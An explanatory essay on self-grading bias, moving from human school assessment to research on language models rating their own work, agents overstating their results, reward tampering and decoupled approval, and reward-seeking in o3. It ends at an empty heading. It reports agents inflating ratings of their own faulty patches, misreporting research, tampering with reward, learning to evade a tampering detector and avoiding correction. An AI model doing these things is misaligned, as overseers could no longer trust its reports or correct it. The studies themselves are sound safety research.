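Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2013), in *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won’t Play*, found that the share of correct answers in monitored classes was 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points lower than in schools with no monitor, depending on the grade and the test. The monitored classes were chosen at random, so it is very unlikely that they were simply weaker. Unmonitored classes at the same schools showed about a fifth of the effect.

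In a questionnaire, fifth-graders with a monitor reported feeling calmer, if anything, than those without one, which suggests that the stranger's presence did not upset them. Answers in the unmonitored classes were more alike, as they would be if pupils had copied from one another or a teacher had supplied the answers. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities, because the monitors both watched the pupils and transcribed their answers. It therefore measures the effect of having outsiders run the whole process, and provides less evidence than the New York pilot about the effect of marking alone.

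The distortion was large enough to make regional comparisons misleading. In one set of results, the presence of monitors lowered scores by 2.6% in the north and 8.9% in the south. IZA World of Labor notes that southern primary pupils outperformed northern ones on the national tests, although international tests had put the south well behind.

It is less clear that teachers in Italy acted out of kindness. If they had wanted to make up for pupils' disadvantages, monitors should have had more effect in classes with poorer parents, and Bertoni and colleagues found no sign of that. Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, cited by Dee and colleagues, trace manipulation in southern Italy to teachers who shirked the tedious job of copying out answers, which suggests that scores can rise because the person recording them avoids the work of doing it properly.

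The monitors did not solve the problem either. Bertoni and Brunello (2021), in *Does monitoring deter future cheating?*, found that a visit still affected a school's scores a year later, but no longer did by the second year.

### England without examinations

England's teacher-assessed grades are a case of general leniency, which the New York method could not have detected. A levels are the exams that most applicants to English universities take at 18, and outside examining boards normally set and mark them. The government cancelled them in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2020, schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved. Ofqual, the exams regulator, adjusted these grades with a statistical model, but the government abandoned the adjusted grades and mainly awarded the schools' own (Tes, *A levels 2021*, 2021). In 2021, teachers set grades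 from mock exams, class tests and coursework.

| Year | Basis of grades | Share at A or A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Mainly teachers' estimates | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessments | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams | 26.5% |
| 2026 | Exams | 28.3% |

The figures up to 2021 come from Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, 2021* (2021), and those for the next two years from EdCentral. The fall after exams returned is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks, because officials decide how many marks an A requires. Whittaker (2026), in *A-level results 2026*, notes that grading was adjusted in 2023 to bring results closer to those before the pandemic. The rise is stronger evidence, because top grades became three-quarters more common in two years when, as EPI (2021) noted, pupils lost a great deal of teaching. Part of the 2021 rise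 may reflect a change in what the grades meant, since teachers assessed pupils only on material they had covered.

Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 said they had predicted how pupils would perform on a "good day" (*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 2020). Suppose that ten pupils would each get an A on four days out of ten. A teacher thinking of a good day would give all ten an A. Each pupil could have achieved that grade, but only about four would have got it in an exam.

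Cambridge Assessment's *Summer 2020 grades were as generous as expected in the circumstances* (2021) describes how the researcher Tom Benton quantified this kind of generosity. Teachers' estimates are less reliable than exams, so honest best guesses would give more pupils a lower grade than they deserved than exams would. Benton calculated the effect of raising grades just enough to keep the share of such pupils at its normal level. The share of grades at A or above would have risen from 25.5% to 36.2%, close to the 37.6% in the grades that schools submitted. In the formula for self-graded quizzes, teachers who are less sure of their judgement can keep *m*, the share of deserving pupils they fail, from rising only by letting *f*, the share of undeserving pupils they pass, increase. Benton allows that the match may be a coincidence. Kindness was also not the only influence on the 2020 grades.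 Booth reported in *Schools Week* that a third of the school staff who answered an Ofqual survey had felt "undue pressure" over them.

The 2021 grades had more safeguards. At least two people took part in each judgement, the head of the school signed the grades off, and exam boards inspected samples of pupils' work. The boards found that the work largely supported the grades, and fewer than 1% of grades changed, according to Schools Week's *A-level results 2021* (2021). Yet these were the highest grades of all. The work could still support them because schools had a good deal of freedom over which work to count. An inspector comparing a grade with the work provided can't tell whether the school picked only the pupil's better work.

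### Do teachers know best?

An exam samples a few hours of a pupil's work, perhaps on a day when the pupil is ill, while a teacher may have watched the pupil for two years. Some of what looks like inflation in New York may therefore have been teachers correcting the exam's mistakes. Just under 60% of the pupils whose scores teachers raised would otherwise have passed within two years, which is consistent with this explanation. But most of them would have passed by retaking the exam after more study, so their later passes wouldn't show that they had known enough the first time.

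There is better evidence that teachers' judgements are informative. In Italy, Bertoni and colleagues compared pupils' class rank on the test with their rank by the teacher's marks from the previous semester. The two ranks agreed more closely where a monitor was present, so teachers' ordinary marks predicted a properly supervised test better than one the school ran itself. But those marks did not count towards the test. The 2014 forecasts that Benton used to estimate teachers' reliability did not decide anyone's A-level grade either, because pupils went on to sit the exams. In 2020 and 2021 teachers' grades did decide the result, but pupils had no summer exam to compare them with. Teachers also predict grades for university applications, where a high prediction can help a pupil, and Ofqual says these predictions tend to be optimistic every year.

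The Italian comparison concerns only the order of pupils within a class, which is what teachers judge best. Ofqual relied on this in 2020 when it asked schools to rank their pupils. Its model then set the spread of grades for each school from the school's past results and its pupils' earlier attainment. This would have limited the rise in top grades to 2.4 percentage points, but it would also have given a school no credit for teaching that had just improved. The model could not produce reliable predictions for small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades there instead. Ranking prevents a teacher from raising the grades of a whole class, but the teacher can still put a likeable pupil above a difficult one, and in New York better-behaved pupils got more of the help.

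## How language models judge their own work

The New York teachers seem to have raised marks because they knew the pupils and wanted them to pass. A language model reviewing its own code has no pupil to help, and it usually has no reason to mislead whoever asked for the review. Such reviews therefore test one part of the second premise, the claim that bias alone can raise a score when the same party controls the work and the grade.

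Researchers have measured two biases in how language models judge their own work. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. An AI tutor shows this bias if it picks its own lesson plans over a rival's equally good ones well over half the time. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. If the tutor rates a lesson plan 8 out of 10 just after writing it, but would rate it 6 if the school pasted it into a new conversation, the extra two points are self-attribution bias.

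A test of self-preference compares different outputs, so the researcher has to know how good each one is. A test of self-attribution bias is easier to interpret because the model rates the same output twice, and only the apparent author changes. The two ratings should be the same, however good the output is.

### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for self-attribution bias. In their main coding experiment, a model received a bug report from a real software project, along with the relevant files, and wrote a patch. A weaker model had already failed to fix these bugs, so wrong patches were likely. The project's tests showed whether each patch worked.

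The model then rated the patch's correctness out of 10 in one of three settings. In the same-turn setting, it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In the previous-turn setting, the patch appeared in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline setting, the user presented the patch in a fresh conversation without saying who wrote it.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn setting and 0.89 in the same-turn setting. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, the model ranked about 1 pair in the wrong order in the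 fresh conversation, but 8 or 11 when the patch was in its own reply. These figures come from one set of patches and are not an average over the ten models. It is also unclear whether the grader was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, because the paper's text and the caption of its chart differ.

Ratings rose most for the broken patches. The bias therefore mainly raises *f* in the formula for self-graded quizzes, the share of bad work that the grader passes. Ratings of working patches may have risen less because they were already closer to the top of the ten-point scale. Either way, a developer who accepts every patch rated 8 or above will accept more of the broken ones.

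The bias also affected judgements of safety. In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that posed as maintainers' instructions and asked for insecure changes. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it appeared to have leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

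Two further comparisons narrow down the cause. In the first, the prompt identified who had written the patch. This made little difference, and a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one. In the second, Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch where the grader's own earlier reply would have been, and the AUROC in the coding experiment stayed at 0.99. In that experiment, neither the label nor the position was enough to produce the large effect, which appeared only when the model's own patch was in its own reply. In a set of computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails, however, position alone shifted the ratings, although none of the graders had produced the actions.

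Developers often test a grader on a fixed collection of work by other people or other models, and the second comparison shows how this can mislead them. A coding agent's reviews would look nearly perfect on such a collection. If the developer used those results to set the minimum rating at which the agent may merge its own patches, the agent would merge more broken patches than the test predicted.

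The experiment also provides some of the best evidence that a model can grade its own work well. In a fresh conversation, the same model that had written the patch put nearly every pair in the right order. The main drawback of starting a fresh conversation is a small amount of extra computation that continuing the old one would avoid. Khullar and colleagues caution that their prompts were simple and their conversations short. Coding agents often work through hundreds of steps before anyone asks for a review, and the experiment doesn't show how large the bias is by then.

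### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

Much of the research on self-preference goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who reported that models could recognise their own text and tended to favour it. The simplest test shows a model pairs of answers, one of them its own, and counts how often it picks its own. A high count does not by itself show bias, because a model that gives better answers than its rival should pick its own more often.

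Suppose a model and a rival answer 100 questions, and the model's answer is better on 80 of them and the rival's on 20. The model votes for itself 85 times, 78 times when its answer is better and 7 times when it's worse. It has overstated its win rate by only five points, although the raw figure of 85% looks like strong self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, break this overstatement down in the same way as Zhou's formula, (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *m*. Here *a* is the share of questions on which the model's answer is better (0.8). The model votes for itself on 7 of the 20 questions where its answer is worse (*f* = 0.35) and fails to on 2 of the 80 where it's better (*m* = 0.025). The result is 0.07 − 0.02, or five points.

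Several research groups had therefore looked only at *f*, on the grounds that a vote for one's own worse answer must be biased. Roytburg and colleagues object that these are the questions the model got wrong. A pupil who can't solve a problem will often be unable to mark it either, whoever wrote the answer. Their remedy is to replace the model's own wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the rival's better answer as it was, and have the model vote again. Self-preference is then

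P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

If the model in the example also voted for someone else's wrong answer 6 times out of 20, only one of its 7 votes for its own wrong answers would suggest a bias toward its own work.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Self-preference almost disappeared in competition mathematics and reversed for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. On those summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summary than for another model's.

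Even with the control, seven of eleven models still favoured their own wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B assigned a 65% probability to choosing its own wrong answer, 23 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. The remaining bias was mostly in larger models, but these make few mistakes, so their estimates rest on small samples (58 questions for Llama 3.3 70B). The control also changed which models showed the most self-preference. In a programming test, Qwen2.5 72B moved from near the bottom of that ranking to the top.

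The model in the example still awards itself seven wins it didn't earn, and these would still mislead the school, so self-graded scores are not 90% less inflated than people had thought. But the remedy depends on the cause of the inflation. If a tutor favours its own work, any equally capable outsider would be a fairer grader. If the tutor can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, an outsider with the same weakness may do no better, and the school needs an answer key or a more capable grader.

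Essays and summaries have no answer key, so a researcher needs some other measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Leaving aside adjustments for the quality being rated and for random error, their model is

grader's score = δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

The term "own" equals 1 if the grader wrote the text, and "family" equals 1 if another model in its family did. Otherwise they equal 0. A generally lenient grader has a high δ, β shows how closely its scores follow the human ones, and γ is its self-preference. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. A text that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the grader wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

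Nine models each answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated every answer for qualities such as completeness and accuracy. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mostly on faithfulness to the source text. The bias was often small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, so 0.02 could decide which of two leading models ranked first. The Claude and GPT models also favoured other members of their own families.

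Under this method, any preference that a model has and people lack could be counted as self-preference. If a grader scores bullet points higher than people do, and also uses more of them, γ will be too high. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked answer length for this problem and found almost no effect, but they could not check every stylistic feature. The method also does not fully answer the objection about ability. A grader's own bad answers all come from prompts it handled badly, while many of the other models' bad answers come from prompts it handled well, where it can detect the errors.

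### Grading with a checklist

A natural way to limit a grader's bias towards its own work is to ask it more precise questions. Many tests of AI systems now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. A criterion such as whether a reply contains any commas might seem to leave a grader little room to favour itself.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models grade one another and themselves in this way. Two of the three tests had objective answers. In one, a program could check whether a reply had followed instructions such as "no commas". In the other, the grader judged whether a piece of code would pass a particular test, and running the code showed whether the grader was right. Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that answers had failed and calculated how often each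 grader wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the grader's rate for its own answers by its average rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means that the grader wrongly passed its own failures twice as often as those of other families, on average. The table shows six of the twelve graders.

| Grader | Following instructions | Passing code tests | Giving medical advice |
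|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Eight of the twelve graders had a ratio clearly above 1 for code. For following instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant, and GPT-5's 1.47 was not one of them. With the same criteria, self-preference was considerably worse when graders chose between two answers side by side than when they worked through a checklist for one answer at a time. Asking for a single overall score led to about as much self-preference as the checklist.

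GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because GPT-5 was the most accurate grader of code. With 97% of its verdicts correct, it very rarely passed other models' failures, which made the ratio's denominator very small. GPT-5 also wrote the best code, and a good programmer's mistakes tend to be subtle. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12. They also took a majority vote of five graders from different families, including GPT-5. The majority still wrongly passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as other families' failures, so some of GPT-5's faulty code would fool almost any grader.

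If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when it writes the code, it may well misread it in the same way when it grades the code. It would then pass its own mistake without recognising or favouring its own work. These comparisons also do not exclude this simple explanation. Roytburg and colleagues tested it for their models by repeating their analysis using only cases in which the other model had given the same wrong answer, and the results were similar. Nobody has done the same for GPT-5's code.

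The third test, HealthBench, covers medical conversations and includes matters of opinion such as tone. It has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. After they allowed for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 inflated its own score by almost 5 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B inflated its own by nearly 11. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more strictly than other models' answers. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that described a fault or concerned when to send someone for emergency care.

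Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, report a more uniform result for image captions. Twelve models wrote 54,000 captions and scored all of them, and each model favoured its own after adjustments for how leniently each model graded and how well it wrote. But the estimate of writing quality came from the same twelve models' scores, and the experiment did not control for captions that a grader was unable to judge.

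More reasoning has not reliably helped. Raising reasoning effort from low to high moved the ratio for instructions from 1.71 to 1.60 for GPT-5 and from 1.56 to 1.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both well within the margin of error. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in the Qwen family. Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about insecure code and found no consistent effect on self-attribution bias.

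The experiments show that some models pass their own bad work more readily than other models' bad work, even when the criterion is objective and the comparison accounts for difficulty. They do not support a general estimate of how large this bias is. The same model can favour itself heavily on code and not at all on medical advice, as gpt-oss-120b did, and a few models are harder on themselves than on others. To know whether a particular model grades its own work fairly, a developer has to test it on the kind of work it will be grading.

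### Familiar text or recognised authorship?

Self-preference has two main explanations. The first is familiarity. A language model writes by choosing words it assigns a high probability, so its own text is unusually predictable to it. Koyama and colleagues suspect that models score predictable text more highly, and that captions from related models benefit for the same reason. The second explanation is that a model recognises its own work and treats it more leniently.

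Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference in code and medical advice, using the nine graders whose internal probabilities they could read. They measured familiarity by how predictable each grader found an answer. If familiarity were the whole explanation, a grader should treat its own answers and equally familiar answers from other models alike. Yet among the most familiar quarter of the code, graders wrongly passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as other models' failures. For medical advice the ratio was only 1.03, but these nine models had shown hardly any self-preference there on average, so there was little to explain. The code result is not conclusive either, because a grader's own answers could still have been the most predictable ones within that quarter.

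They then asked each grader whether it had written each answer. For code, the ratio was 1.88 for the grader's own answers that it claimed and 0.72 for those it did not claim. Recognition could explain this difference, but the cause could also run the other way, since a model might be more inclined to claim code that it already judges correct.

Khullar and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem, because they controlled what the grader knew about authorship. Its results fit neither explanation well. If models were lenient because they believed they were the author, telling them so should have raised their ratings, but it had little effect. If familiar text were enough, the patch should have been rated just as highly in the fresh conversation, where every word was the same. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to the way people defend a decision because they have already made it,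 and suggest that training models to behave coherently may contribute, but they leave the mechanism to future work. Self-preference and self-attribution bias may also have different causes, in which case we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by editing a model's internal activity. In *Breaking the Mirror*, they had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and used a panel of three other models to decide which summary was better. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activations in biased and unbiased votes, then added this difference while the model was voting. In one version, where the prompt did not say who wrote each summary, this reversed 97% of the votes in which the model had wrongly chosen its own summary, but also 87% of the votes in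 which it had rightly done so. The edit had mostly made the model vote against its own summaries, whether or not they were better. Warning the model about self-preference in the prompt corrected none of the wrong votes.

### How agents describe their own research

In these experiments, a model gives a number or a vote. A research agent also writes up its findings, which gives it many more ways to make a result look better than it is.

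Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The summary *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. According to the full report of the same title (Owen, 2026), the agents' write-ups overstated these results.

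*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which agents had six days and a similar budget to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and firmly rejected both. One recurring failure was poor judgement of what makes research good enough to publish, and a second model given the same task failed in the same ways. The reviewers had a stake in the comparison too, since the research questions were their own, but they also knew those questions better than anyone else.

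Epoch has also tested models on its staff's ordinary work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models had met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so even a very capable agent's report that it has finished a task needs checking. However, Epoch supplied the tasks and the standard, and a panel of outsiders would have made the finding more convincing.

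These tests used much newer models than the controlled experiments, whose graders all date from 2025 or earlier. But the tests can't show that the agents were biased towards their own work in particular, because a model that exaggerates everyone's results would also exaggerate its own. To check, a researcher could ask an agent to write up another agent's failed project from the logs, and see whether it overstates those results as much as its own.

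## AI agents that can reach their own tests or reward

An agent that can edit its test files or the record of its scores can change the measurement itself, whereas a flattering report of its own research affects only what readers believe. In training, changes to the measurement also shape what the agent learns to do, which is the optimisation route in the second premise.

### How training rewards a changed score

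Suppose the school trains its AI tutor by reinforcement learning, using the recorded quiz average as the reward, and the tutor still has the password to the gradebook. At each step, the tutor either teaches a lesson, which raises the recorded average by 5 points, or changes the gradebook, which raises it by 20 points but teaches students nothing. At first, the tutor teaches on 99% of steps and changes the gradebook on 1%, perhaps by accident while saving a file.

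The average reward is then 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 20, or 5.15 points. Policy gradient methods, which are commonly used in training, make an action more likely when its reward is above the agent's average and less likely when it is below. Teaching earns 0.15 points less than the average, and changing the gradebook earns 14.85 more. The tutor therefore changes the gradebook slightly more often, which raises the average and leaves teaching further below it. Once the tutor changes the gradebook half the time, the average is 12.5 and teaching falls short by 7.5. If training continues, the tutor will eventually stop teaching almost entirely, while its recorded average rises to a new high.

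The tutor can learn to change the gradebook without wanting a high score or even knowing what a gradebook is. The training program receives only an action and a number, which don't show whether the number rose because the pupils learnt something. The tutor will learn this only if it can reach the gradebook, tries changing it at least once, and scores higher by doing so than by teaching. Taking away the password removes its access. Relying on the tutor never to try is risky, because a more capable agent is more likely to come across the gradebook and understand what it does.

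### Flawed tests and tampered rewards

An agent can also earn reward it doesn't deserve without changing how it is measured. If the tutor learns that the quiz never includes mixed fractions and stops teaching them, it is exploiting a flawed test, as teachers do when they shift their time to tested topics. If it rewrites the marking program, that is reward tampering, a term that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reserves for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward.

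Reward tampering can take two forms. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns information into a reward, as when a tutor makes the marking program pass everybody. In input tampering, the agent leaves the rule alone and corrupts the information, as when the tutor feeds invented answer sheets to an unaltered marking program. In a biological example of tampering from 1954, rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. They pressed it so persistently that they neglected food and sleep.

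The boundary is not always sharp. Everitt and colleagues also count input tampering as a kind of exploiting, since the reward function responds to false information as its designer wrote it to. Whether an action is tampering also depends on what the designer expected the agent to leave alone. A tutor that lowers the pass mark is tampering if the school set the mark, but may be doing its job if the school asked it to choose one. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, because adding mixed fractions to the quiz would fix the flawed test but wouldn't protect the gradebook.

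### Agents that could reset their reward

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested what happens when agents can reach their own reward signal. The agents were small neural networks learning to use a key and a door in a simulated grid. They earned a reward for completing the task and a bonus for satisfying four artificial needs, which worked a little like hunger. Seeing something new, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a door each relieved one need. A computer search had chosen the settings of these needs to help agents learn.

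Metoyer then trained 20 agents with an extra action that reset all four needs to zero, which gave them the whole remaining bonus without any penalty. Another 20 trained without it. The main measure, the average success rate over the course of training, was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 runs without the reset ended with an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 4 of the 20 with it. Metoyer had publicly registered a prediction of this collapse before running the test. In a separate set of runs, agents with no bonus scored 0.286, so a bonus that agents could give themselves seems to have been worse than none.

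The agents gained very little from the reset. They could collect at most about 0.64 per attempt from the needs, and agents without the reset already averaged 0.592. Agents with it averaged 0.637, less than 8% more. They also didn't press it compulsively. Near the end of training, they chose it on 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. The more likely problem is that they could collect the bonus without the key or the door, so it no longer guided them towards either.

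The experiment used one small task and one reward design, and the reset carried no penalty, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to other systems. But it does show a weakness in how developers choose rewards. The search compared many settings, but only in environments without a reset, so it could not rule out settings that would fail once a reset was available.

### Paths from action to reward

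Everitt and colleagues analyse such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Even then, the agent may have no incentive, for example because its reward is already as high as it can be.

Three paths matter here:

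- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → link between the world and the reward function's information → that information → reward

The tutor follows the first path when it teaches, the second when it rewrites the marking program, and the third when it invents answer sheets. Only the first works by changing what the pupils know. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will receive by whichever path, so it has an incentive to tamper with the reward function (the second path) or the input (the third).

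One way to remove the incentive on the second path is to have the agent judge its plans by the current reward function. Let *S*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, Θₜ the reward function in force at that time, and Θₖ the reward function in force at time *k*, when the agent is choosing its plan. The two kinds of agent maximise

standard agent: sum over future times *t* of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

current-function agent: sum over future times *t* of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

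When a standard tutor considers rewriting the marking program, it predicts high marks because the new program will award them. A current-function tutor instead predicts how the present program would mark the same pupils. The pupils would know no more about fractions than before, so the tutor gains nothing by rewriting the program. It can still do so, but the change no longer affects the quantity it is maximising.

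This creates another difficulty, because the school may need to correct the marking program. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two switches determine whether each kind of object adds or subtracts a point. The designer wants diamonds, but the switches are mistakenly set to reward rocks at first. The agent can flip the switches itself, and a user will set them correctly if the agent comes past. The table gives the best strategy for three kinds of agent.

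| How the agent judges plans | What it does about the switches | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward functions that will be in force later | Sets both to add points | Rocks and diamonds |
| By the current function, allowing for how a change would alter its later behaviour | Avoids the switches and the user | Rocks |
| By the current function, ignoring how a change would alter its later behaviour | Leaves the switches alone and lets the user correct them | Diamonds |

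The second agent doesn't tamper, but it avoids correction, because a corrected agent would stop collecting the rocks it currently values. The third plans as if its current reward function will always guide it, so it gains nothing by avoiding the user. But this also leaves it with no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

These results hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If pupils study harder under a strict marker, that condition fails, and the tutor would have a reason to change the marking to influence them. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is later in force. For the second agent, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.

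Judging by the current reward function doesn't block the third path, because the current marking program would also give high marks to invented answer sheets. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. A tutor that had invented the answers would presumably still believe that its pupils couldn't add fractions. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs accurately, which is hard with a large neural network. If the reward function measures the wrong thing, none of these designs helps unless somebody corrects the function.

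### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) changed the training procedure so that the agent learns from approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

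Suppose a supervisor gives the tutor's lessons 5 points of approval and its gradebook changes 0, but every gradebook change adds 20 points to whatever feedback arrives at that moment. In ordinary training, a gradebook change then receives 20 points and a lesson receives 5. Under decoupled approval, if the tutor changes the gradebook on one step in ten, the tampering adds 20 points to one score in ten, or 2 points on average, regardless of which action the supervisor is judging. Lessons then average 7 points and gradebook changes 2, the same 5-point gap as without tampering.

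More generally, let δ(*k*) be the true approval of the action *k* that the agent asks about, and let *c* be the corruption from the action it carries out. The recorded feedback is

δ(*k*) + *c*

Because the agent draws the two actions independently, *c* has the same average for every *k*. The expected policy gradient depends only on differences between actions, so *c* cancels out.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world, where an agent earned points by collecting apples. Movable blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could corrupt the feedback by disturbing the blocks. The approval rows in the table are for policy gradient training.

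| Training | Attempts with tampering | Average points on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row probably comes from accidental knocks, since that agent had nothing to gain by disturbing the blocks. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level, but most of the reduction came from using approval, even without decoupling. Approval already accounts for later consequences, so the agent only needs to choose the best immediate action and has no reason to seek out chances to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

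The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But when Uesato and colleagues used it to penalise an agent during training, the agent eventually learned to tamper without triggering it. A detector's record on earlier agents is therefore weak evidence that it will catch an agent whose training rewards getting past it.

Decoupled approval rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the approval is accurate. In the experiment, the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the results can't show how well a human supervisor would do. Judging an action that nobody carries out is also harder, because the supervisor has to imagine its consequences. The second assumption is that tampering raises the feedback for every action equally. If the tutor persuaded the head teacher that changing gradebooks was good teaching, approval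 would rise for gradebook changes in particular, and the corruption would no longer cancel out. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It did not hold exactly in their simulated world either, but the method still worked there.

### Do models seek reward?

Some researchers object that worries about tampering misunderstand what reward does. They argue that reward adjusts a model during training, and that a model can learn to write good programs without having any notion of reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that this is possible. The tutor's training also went wrong without any such notion, so the second premise does not depend on whether a model pursues reward. But whether it does affects how far the problem could spread. A tutor that had only picked up the habit of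 changing one gradebook might behave normally at a school with different software, while a tutor that tries to work out what its grader rewards could look for a new way to get that reward.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, measured this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. They used training because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the work.

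They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

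So at least some models come to act on their beliefs about what earns reward, and more training can strengthen this tendency. The study doesn't show how common this is in released models, which also go through safety training. The effect varied between tests, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some contexts but not others.

### How often agents cheat

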